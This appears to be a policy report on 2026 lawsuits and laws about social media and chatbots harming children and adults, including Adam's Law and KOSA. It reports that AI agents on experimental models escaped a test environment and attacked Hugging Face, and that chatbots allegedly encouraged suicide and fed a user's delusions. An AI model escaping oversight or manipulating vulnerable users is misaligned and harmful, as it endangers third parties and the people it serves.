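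The jurors decided that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming Kaley. Under California law, a substantial factor must be more than trivial, but it need not be the only or main cause. The verdict therefore can't settle the researchers' dispute about why teenagers' mental health declined in so many countries. A jury could reach the same verdict even if the sceptics are right about the average teenager.

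Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July. Their lawyers repeatedly raised Section 230 during the trial, so the appeal will probably test whether a jury can separate the autoplay feature from the content it plays. If Kaley loses on that point, thousands of similar suits would be weakened. Meanwhile, the companies are avoiding juries by settling. Meta settled during jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, and Snap, the last defendant, settled with two plaintiffs the following Monday.

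The day before Kaley's verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. It found that Meta had misrepresented the safety of Instagram and Facebook and exposed young users to sexual exploitation and mental health harm, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered Meta to reduce addictive features, improve age checks, cap the hours that under-17s spend on its platforms and limit how its chatbots interact with children. A ruling in a social media case therefore already regulates an AI product. Meta said it would appeal.

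After the two March verdicts, a campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) said Big Tech's "free rein" to harm children was over. But Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) notes that Meta's share price barely moved after the August ruling, and that the $942 million it owes in the New Mexico case is less than six days of its 2025 profit of about $60 billion.

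Later sums were harder to dismiss. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta together in federal court, and California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first, in August, before Gonzalez Rogers and an advisory jury (Bansal, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, 2026). The states alleged that Meta had broken their consumer protection laws and COPPA, the federal law on children's data. Within days Meta agreed to pay $17 billion (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

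The largest award came in a case that did not concern children. In October another New Mexico judge, Francis Mathew, ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, about five months of its 2025 profit, for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. The jury had counted about 43.9 million violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000, for a maximum of nearly $219.5 billion. Mathew cut the penalty to about $570 per violation. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the debt grows by 15% a year until Meta pays and that Meta has signalled an appeal.

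### The families' suits against chatbot makers

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and killed himself in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's maker, Character Technologies. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. Her lawyers treated the chatbot as a defective product. They alleged that it passed itself off as a real person, that the company let children use it without proper age checks, and that the app did not respond adequately when Sewell talked about suicide.

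Section 230 was an uncertain defence for Character Technologies because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model. Its motion to dismiss relied mainly on the First Amendment instead, arguing that users have a right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech, because the companies had not explained why words assembled by a language model should count. She allowed the product claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. Design-defect claims therefore remain useful against chatbot makers even when Section 230 is not an obstacle, because a court can rule on a product's design without regulating speech.

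Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed it. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. The settlement leaves open whether a jury would have held the design responsible for Sewell's death.

Research on AI incidents gives the design theory some support. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI, and attributed Sewell's death to overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design. They point out that a long relationship with a chatbot can end badly even if no single reply is dangerous, so a company that checks replies one at a time could miss the problem. Their coders agreed only moderately on what went wrong in each incident (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67,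 where 0.80 is the usual standard for firm conclusions), and press reports and court filings are poor evidence of what caused a suicide.

The best-known suit against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of the model, GPT-4o, to get ahead of a competitor. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that Adam broke its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards. The allegation about rushed testing is the most relevant to frontier models, because a court would have to consider how much testing a careful developer does before a release.

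Later cases have focused less on children. In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, and six of the seven users were adults. The next month the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI over her death. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. If courts accept that a developer owes a duty to people who never used its product, they would remove one obstacle to liability for larger disasters, whose victims would mostly be bystanders.

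### The same lawyers, campaigners and officials

The Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm that Matthew Bergman founded in 2021 to sue platforms on behalf of families, also brought Garcia's case and the seven suits filed in November 2025. It worked on them with the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal advocacy group run by Meetali Jain that also worked with the Raine family's lawyers. The Center for Humane Technology, co-founded by the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris and best known for criticizing social media, advised on *Garcia*. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, testified to the Senate about social media in 2023 and about chatbots in 2025, at the same hearing as Garcia and Adam Raine's father.

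The two sets of lawsuits also share some defendants. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how the companies test for and monitor harm to children, and how they make money from keeping users engaged. Four of the seven run or own social media platforms that families were already suing. The inquiry is an industry study and doesn't accuse any company of breaking the law, but commission staff can use what they learn in later cases.

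State attorneys general have also sued chatbot makers. Kentucky, one of the four states that took Meta to federal trial in August, has sued Character Technologies. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the suit the first of its kind by any state. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts: four of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the public at large. The product liability counts could matter most, because the seller of a defective product can be liable without having been careless. Uthmeier also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable.

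By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The complaints involve adults who received dangerous medical advice and people whose paranoia ChatGPT allegedly encouraged.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It told the court that it could not support the business in its present form because of high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). The lawsuits evidently contributed, but the company also said AI entertainment was costly to develop, and it might have failed even if it had not been sued.

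A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims usually wait behind secured lenders, and a buyer can often take the business free of its old debts. In early December the company announced that a bidder had won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. New Mexico's first jury award against Meta was nearly twelve times as much. If Garcia had won a comparable verdict, she could have collected very little of it from Character Technologies, though Google could have paid.

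States have more power than families in the bankruptcy, because the pause on lawsuits mostly does not stop regulators from enforcing the law. Two days after the filing, attorneys general from both parties warned the court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and users' data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Character.AI says the accounts and data of under-18s will not pass to the buyer.

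### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. On 16 November, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance.

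Bonta's lawyers allege that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. They say that the company learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. They quote current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he objects to.

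This argument doesn't depend on a child being hurt, but it uses familiar legal tools. Florida's suit over ChatGPT's users also alleges deception and public nuisance, and New Mexico beat Meta by arguing deception. Bonta's dealings with OpenAI over safety also go back to the children's cases. In September 2025, after the Raine family sued, he and Delaware's attorney general wrote to the company about children who had come to harm. The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* reported that his office was also examining the company's corporate restructuring at the time. Later that month he told Bloomberg he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman. He would very likely have acted on a cyberattack without the children's cases, but his office had already spent a year questioning OpenAI's safety promises.

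OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point may help Bonta, because if every lab knew that its models might behave this way, OpenAI will struggle to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of states asking the company for answers about the breach. Pennsylvania also signed the warning in Character.AI's bankruptcy.

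### Can lawsuits reduce catastrophic risk?

An ordinary injury suit needs an injured plaintiff, a harm the defendant could have foreseen, and a defendant who can pay. It also comes after the injury, which is a serious drawback for a harm as large as a pandemic.

State suits partly solve the problem of finding an injured plaintiff. In the New Mexico privacy case, Meta objected that the state never showed any resident had seen, relied on or been harmed by the company's statements, and the judge still ordered it to pay $25 billion. Before anyone is hurt, an attorney general could likewise sue an AI developer for lying about its safeguards. But deception claims work only against companies that have made promises, so on their own they give developers a reason to say little. Laws that require developers to publish their safety plans reduce that problem, because the plan becomes a statement that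 a court can compare with what the company did.

A public nuisance claim does not depend on a promise, but judges are wary of applying nuisance law too broadly. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of lawful products. California's case is stronger in one respect, because Bonta's complaint is about an actual attack on a third party, not a lawful sale.

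Proving that the harm was foreseeable is probably easier than it looks, because AI companies publish warnings about catastrophic misuse of their own models. Causation is a harder question. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen, the developer will argue that the terrorist's crime, rather than any carelessness of its own, legally caused the deaths. Courts sometimes reject that argument when the crime was exactly the danger the defendant should have guarded against, but no court has ruled on it for a frontier model.

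The most serious problem with relying on lawsuits is that a defendant can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is considering a test with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm to the world is $10 billion. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, however large the damage, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million, and fear of lawsuits gives it no reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster.

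Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a partial remedy in which courts would award punitive damages in smaller cases when the same conduct could easily have caused a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. The Hugging Face break-in is the sort of case he has in mind, because an extensive failure of control caused only limited losses. The main legal difficulty is that the US Supreme Court has said punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, which would usually keep the award small when the compensation is small.

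Lawsuits are also slow. The New Mexico privacy judgment is for conduct exposed in the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, and the state's attorney general expects an appeal to take another three or four years. OpenAI will have retired the models that attacked Hugging Face long before an appeals court could rule on them. A judge can order changes sooner, as Biedscheid did, but he was dealing with age checks and feeds that were already public. Judges have much less experience deciding when a laboratory may safely test a model that nobody outside it has seen.

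Lawsuits are good at forcing companies to hand over documents. Mathew's ruling quotes an email in which Zuckerberg, discussing a change to privacy settings, told staff to give users a chance to adjust them but "obviously don't encourage it". Mathew also cited 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years and found that Facebook had repeated its promises after employees warned it could not keep them. No AI developer would volunteer similar documents, and Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If his case survives a motion to dismiss, his lawyers can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce the rest.

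Companies can limit this disclosure by settling. Meta's $17 billion deal ended a trial at which Zuckerberg was due to testify, and *Garcia* ended before its evidence reached a jury. The threat of disclosure may also discourage companies from studying their own products, because Meta's research on teenagers became some of the best evidence against it. An AI developer's lawyers could decide that tests for dangerous capabilities carry the same risk. Suits like Bonta's are therefore safer alongside laws that require developers to assess catastrophic risks and report the results, because developers then can't protect themselves by skipping the tests.

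## Laws and bills on children and chatbots in California and Congress

Lawsuits start after someone gets hurt, but legislators can set duties in advance. Many now say they want to do that for chatbots because they failed to do it for social media. Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote California's two chatbot laws, spoke of "the consequences of our inaction" on social media when he presented the second one, according to *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* (2026), from Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's office. California has got further than Congress, which has passed one law on AI-made images and left several children's bills unfinished.

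### California's two bills in 2025

In September 2025 California's legislature sent Governor Newsom two bills on companion chatbots, and he signed the milder one, Padilla's SB 243. The law covers any AI system that gives humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots, video game characters and standalone voice assistants. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, not how a company markets it, it probably covers a general assistant like ChatGPT as well as Character.AI.

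The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) sets out chatbot companies' duties. A company must have and publish a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing suicidal content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. It must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

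The weak point is the word "knows". As with COPPA, a company that never asked about age could mostly ignore the rules for minors.

The stricter bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to children unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges, as Tech Policy Press reported. The state's attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, according to Newsday.

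SB 243 regulates what a company does, and a company can show that it has a protocol. AB 1064 would have been harder to comply with because it covered what a chatbot might do. Language models produce slightly different replies each time, so a developer can test a chatbot thousands of times and show that a bad reply is rare, but not that it is impossible. After the Setzer and Raine cases, developers would also have had difficulty arguing that such a reply was unforeseeable. On a strict reading, few chatbots would have been legal for minors under AB 1064.

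Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October, writing that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, in a message quoted by StateScoop. The bill's supporters could fairly answer that the Senate had already narrowed it to companion chatbots and the worst behaviour, as the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records. Some of them would also have welcomed a ban on AI companions for children. They mainly disagreed with Newsom about whether the word "foreseeably" in the bill would have kept the ban that narrow.

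Industry lobbying helps explain the outcome. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, came to support SB 243 after it was amended, while Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight dropped their support because they considered it too weak, and backed AB 1064 instead (CalMatters, 2025). The association called for a veto of AB 1064, arguing that it had vague definitions and "unreasonable knowledge standards" (CCIA, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids*, 2025).

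California's legislature passed laws on both child safety and catastrophic AI risk in 2025. The list of signed bills from Governor Gavin Newsom's office (2025) includes SB 243 and a law on age signals for apps, as well as SB 53, the frontier safety law. One session in one state isn't enough to settle whether child safety crowds out laws on catastrophic risk.

### The ballot measure

Newsom promised a new bill for 2026, but Common Sense Media and OpenAI each prepared a ballot initiative on children and chatbots without waiting for it. CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's included new bans on children's use of certain AI systems. Each initiative had a clause providing that the one with more "yes" votes would prevail, so if both had passed, OpenAI's could have cancelled the stricter one.

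On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their rival California ballot measures. Common Sense Media (2026) says the combined measure would require age assurance and parental controls, and would ban simulated romance, manipulation through emotional dependency and advertising aimed at children. The alliance was odd because, as KQED noted, OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, a California bill on children and chatbots, only months earlier. Some advocates guessed that OpenAI feared a ban and wanted a compromise first.

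Many child safety groups disliked the deal. Once voters approve a measure like this, legislators need a two-thirds vote to change it. One critic told LAist that this would make it hard to respond to new dangers, which is a strong objection when the technology changes every few months. A coalition of child safety, civil society and technology policy groups argued for the ordinary legislative process instead, and the two sponsors halted the campaign.

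### Adam's Law

SB 1119, which Padilla wrote with Bauer-Kahan and Wicks, kept the measure's framework. The legislature named the bill after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, along with 12 other bills on children online. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing over his death, supported SB 1119.

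*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a company to determine users' ages or give every user the protections meant for children. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. By default, a child's chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation to the next or send push notifications, and it limits use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change those settings. Independent auditors check compliance, and a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue.

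The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from doing certain things with children, including encouraging self-harm, claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest, flattering excessively and discouraging breaks. Much of this comes from the vetoed AB 1064, with one change that made it acceptable to Newsom and OpenAI. A foreseeable failure would have made the product illegal for children under AB 1064, but under Adam's Law a failure is illegal only if the company did not take reasonable measures against it.

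Legislators weakened some parts of the bill over the summer and strengthened others. The version that the Assembly committee considered on 1 July would have required a company to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm, and to send every audit report to the attorney general. Under the final law, a company that detects a credible and imminent threat of suicide can either notify the parent or connect the child directly to a helpline, and the attorney general can request audits only for cause. But the final law also has rules against romance and against encouraging emotional reliance, which were not in the committee's summary of the July version. It also requires companies to keep conversations for at least three years if they know that those conversations caused a child's death or serious self-harm, which will help families who sue.

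Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) opposed SB 1119 unless the legislature amended it, but they preferred it to the ballot measure. In CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), they called it a step in the right direction because "all stakeholders can have a seat at the table" in the legislature.

### Other states

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, slightly before California's, and requires similar suicide protocols and reminders. Legislators across the country have since introduced many more bills, nearly 100 by August according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Most state bills never become law.

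PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) attributes the states' activity to a lack of legislation from Congress. Technology companies have responded by helping to draft the state laws. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes companies seeking wording that would exempt some of their main products. The definitions in these laws therefore deserve as much attention as the duties, since an exemption for a popular assistant could leave most children without the law's protection.

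### The one federal law: TAKE IT DOWN

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, is the only one of these federal measures to have become law. The Senate passed it without objection, the House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. It makes publishing such images, including AI-made ones, a crime and requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had a year to set up a removal process, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been able to enforce the removal requirements since May 2026.

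Free speech groups objected that a 48-hour deadline encourages platforms to remove images before checking them, and that the law gives the person who posted a lawful image no way to contest its removal. The bill passed easily anyway, probably because the harm is specific, the victim can identify it, and nobody had to agree about the causes of teenage depression to support the bill.

Senators have tried to extend the idea. In January 2026 they passed a bill that would let people sue over intimate deepfakes, but the House had not taken it up by mid-November, when Mollenkamp reported that Paris Hilton and other advocates were pressing for a vote. In June the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill that would require platforms to remove unlicensed AI-generated likenesses of people, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

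### Duty of care or "reasonable policies"

The main dispute in Congress is about how much to require of social media companies, and it has also held up rules on chatbots. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), sponsored by Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would give platforms a duty of care to prevent harms to minors, including eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety. The Senate passed the bill by 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not act, and the sponsors reintroduced it the next year.

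The House wrote its own version as part of the KIDS Act, which combines 12 bills. According to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), the House version's central provision would require platforms to "establish, implement, maintain, and enforce reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms: threats of physical violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and deceptive financial practices.

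If an endless feed kept a 13-year-old awake until three every morning, the government could argue under KOSA that a careful company would have switched the feed off for children, and that leaving it on broke the duty of care. The KIDS Act would not require the company's policies to address compulsive use, because it is not one of the listed harms. The Act would require the company to offer a control that limits features like the feed, but someone would have to turn it on.

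Both standards depend on what is "reasonable", so their wording may matter less than the difference between the lists. An industry source told Roll Call that companies know how to work under a "reasonable" standard, while the duty of care is less tested. This suggests that companies do see a difference between the standards, though they may simply prefer the bill that omits depression.

Opponents of the House bill also worry that it would weaken lawsuits against companies. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said it would let companies win dismissal of cases like the ones they lost in New Mexico and California. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, called it a shield. The argument is plausible because a company that complies with a federal standard can argue in court that it has taken the care the law requires. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the House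 compromise, answered that the bill was "a floor, not the ceiling", according to Roll Call, and that states could still pass and enforce stronger laws, including a duty of care.

Pallone had won that point only days before the vote. In May, 44 attorneys general had told Congress in a letter that the bill would override state laws on chatbots and other subjects. *Don't Call It Kids' Safety if Kids Aren't Safe* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, lists signers from both Republican and Democratic states. The compromise allowed stricter state laws and added data privacy rules for minors, and 15 children's and medical groups endorsed it. On 29 June the House passed the bill by 267 to 117, under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

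Blumenthal had already called the compromise "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA by voice vote and sent it to the Senate floor. The House and Senate still had to settle their differences, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). Blackburn had meanwhile been negotiating with the White House over a package that would combine KOSA with limits on state AI laws.

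### The chatbot bills in the Senate

On 30 April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which Blumenthal wrote with the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley. According to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, the bill would ban AI companions for minors, make all chatbots disclose that they are not human, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026) reports that it would also make every chatbot verify its users' ages. The GUARD Act is stricter than the California bill that Newsom vetoed, because it would bar a 17-year-old from using even a companion that had passed every safety test.

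Blumenthal has explained the bill as a lesson from social media. "I'm done with 'trust us,'" he told the committee, according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*. He also said that the bill grew directly out of the work on AI that he and Hawley began in 2023. That work was much broader, and their framework that year proposed licensing companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. The children's bill was the part of their work that every member of the Judiciary Committee could support. The focus on children may have crowded out the broader plan, reducing a proposal for the most powerful models to a rule about companion chatbots. But a licensing bill might have failed anyway, and the senators may have found a way to keep Congress working on AI.

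The Commerce Committee approved three AI bills alongside KOSA on 5 August. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* describes them:

- The CHATBOT Act, by the committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, and three colleagues, would require family accounts through which parents can oversee a child's chatbot use. Teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account. Companies would have to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts.
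- The Youth AI Privacy Act, by Senator Markey, the author of COPPA, would ban advertising to minors in chatbots and limit how long a chatbot can keep and use memories of a child's conversations.
- The Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act would order a scientific study of AI toys and a joint plan from two federal agencies. It would not set any rules for toys itself.

Cruz's CHATBOT Act would leave decisions about children's chatbot use to parents, while Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors. Congress could pass both, allowing family accounts for ordinary assistants and banning companions, but the effect would depend heavily on how the law distinguished the two. Adam Raine's case suggests that this could be difficult, since he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork.

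Parental choice was also the issue in a dispute over chatbot memory. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that Cruz wanted to let parents choose a longer retention period because memory makes a chatbot more useful for tasks such as learning a language. Cantwell replied that unlimited memory was a risk to children. Both are probably right, because the memory that lets a chatbot track a child's progress in Spanish also lets it act like a friend who knows the child's troubles.

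Markey's bill needed a concession to get through committee. The committee removed the provision letting individuals sue, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, still supports the bill.

### Where the bills stood at the end of 2026

None of these children's bills had become law by mid-November. The KIDS Act had passed only the House, while KOSA, the GUARD Act and the three AI bills had cleared only Senate committees. A sixth Senate bill, the SCREEN Act on age checks for pornography sites, won a 15–13 party-line committee vote on 5 August, but the committee has to vote again because too few senators were present in person. Any bill that has not passed both chambers will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

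A bill from Hawley and Richard Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, had the best remaining chance of passing. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated their abuse, and would penalise certain platforms that fail to report child sexual abuse material. Senators had put it into a package of agreed amendments to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Durbin, who retires in January, urged colleagues to complete work on it. But the House and Senate must agree on one text of the defence bill, and negotiators often drop provisions unrelated to defence.

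On 16 November Hawley and Durbin also introduced a bill that would prevent companies from using arbitration clauses in cases where a minor was harmed online. At a hearing the next day, Hawley accused the gaming platform Roblox of using such clauses to keep exploited children out of court. The bill could also matter to families suing chatbot makers, because the terms a teenager accepts when signing up can include such a clause.

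The table compares the main measures. KOSA's entries on age checks, lawsuits and state laws refer to the version the Senate passed in 2024. A dash marks a feature absent from a bill's published summaries.

| Measure | Main duty | Age checks | Parental controls | Can families sue? | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California law) | Suicide protocol and AI disclosure | None | None | Yes | Not applicable |
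| Adam's Law (California law) | Risk assessment and limits on chatbot behaviour | Yes, or protect all users | Yes | Yes, for actual harm | Not applicable |
| KOSA | Duty of care | Not required | Yes | No | Stronger laws allowed |
| KIDS Act | Reasonable policies | Not explicitly required | Yes, including for chatbots | – | Stronger laws allowed |
| GUARD Act | No AI companions for minors | Yes, for all chatbots | – | – | – |
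| CHATBOT Act | Reasonable efforts against obscene and suicidal content | – | Yes, through family accounts | – | – |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | No advertising to minors and limits on memory | – | – | Removed in committee | – |
| Hawley–Durbin exploitation bill | Liability for promoting or facilitating abuse | – | – | Yes | – |

### What came from social media and what is new

The provisions on settings and access came mostly from the fight over social media. KOSA already included parental tools and protective defaults for minors when it passed the Senate in 2024, before most legislators had heard of companion chatbots. That year California limited addictive feeds and notifications, and Adam's Law applies similar limits to chatbots. Markey's advertising ban continues his campaign since COPPA, and California's age check for chatbots uses a signal the state created for apps in general.

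The provisions on what a chatbot may say, such as the rule against declaring love for a child, are new. Social media bills did not need them because a social media company does not normally write the messages children receive. The rules on flattery, memory and claims of consciousness were also written for AI.

Ambrose, whose think tank generally favours light regulation, argues that the borrowed provisions are the weak ones, citing age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. The argument is partly persuasive. A two-hour daily limit makes sense if harm grows with use, as it may for an endless feed, but a chatbot can give a suicidal child dangerous advice in two minutes. Still, a long relationship with a chatbot can go wrong without any single dangerous reply, as Jiao and colleagues noted in their study of incidents, and time limits do address that. Such limits seem worth having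 alongside the new rules but would be a poor substitute for them.

Borrowing from earlier laws also carries a legal risk. In 2022 California passed a law, also written by Wicks, that required online services to assess the risks to children before launching new features. In 2024 a federal appeals court kept that requirement on hold, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment by making companies give opinions on, and reduce, children's exposure to harmful content. Adam's Law also requires a risk assessment before release. California can argue that a company assessing its own chatbot is testing a product, not judging other people's speech, but challengers could cite the 2024 ruling.

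### The free speech objections and the sponsors' replies

Critics of KOSA worry most about how platforms would react to it. A company can't tell which post about dieting or depression will harm which teenager, so the safest course is to hide the whole subject, including posts that would have helped. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill "a dangerous assault on free speech" because it lets the government define protected content as dangerous to minors. Senator Edward J. Markey has a related concern about who would enforce the law. In a statement from his office (2026), he said it could be "weaponized against LGBTQ+ young people" and accused Trump's FTC of targeting transgender children.

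KOSA's sponsors reply that the duty concerns design. Cantwell said it would require reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm from companies' design choices, and the 2024 text provided that platforms need not stop a minor from deliberately searching for something. This reply works well for autoplay and notifications, which a company can change without looking at a post, but less well for depression and eating disorders, where it is hard to say what a platform should do without asking what the child is seeing.

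The KIDS Act avoids part of this problem by leaving those harms out, but critics still object to it. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, argued that the government can pursue people who misuse a service but can't "redesign the architecture of the places we use for speech". *The House Passed The KIDS Act* (McKinney, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes the package as an attempt to control Americans' web browsing and private messaging. McKinney's colleague Joe Mullin argued that services will have to find out which users are teenagers to avoid liability, even though the bill does not explicitly require it. The final version also dropped a clause protecting encryption. *The KIDS Act Is Not All Right* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the package "cobbled-together". Even NetChoice,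 an industry group that prefers the KIDS Act to the Senate bill, said it fails the First Amendment test.

Civil liberties groups have criticised the GUARD Act's language as too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Blumenthal told the committee that lobbyists would talk a lot about the First Amendment and urged senators to listen to the parents. A court would need a legal argument, and Cruz made one for the SCREEN Act, noting that the Supreme Court had upheld a similar Texas law in 2025. But that case concerned pornography, which states have long been able to keep from children, so it gives less support to barring minors from chatbots that talk about homework and loneliness.

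Chatbot laws may still be easier to defend in court than social media laws. A rule against a chatbot flirting with a child doesn't restrict another user's speech, and in Garcia's case Judge Conway was not ready to treat a chatbot's output as speech. If appeals courts eventually decide that it is speech, the lists of things a chatbot may not tell a child will be the parts of these laws most vulnerable to challenge.

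### Whether any of them reaches frontier models

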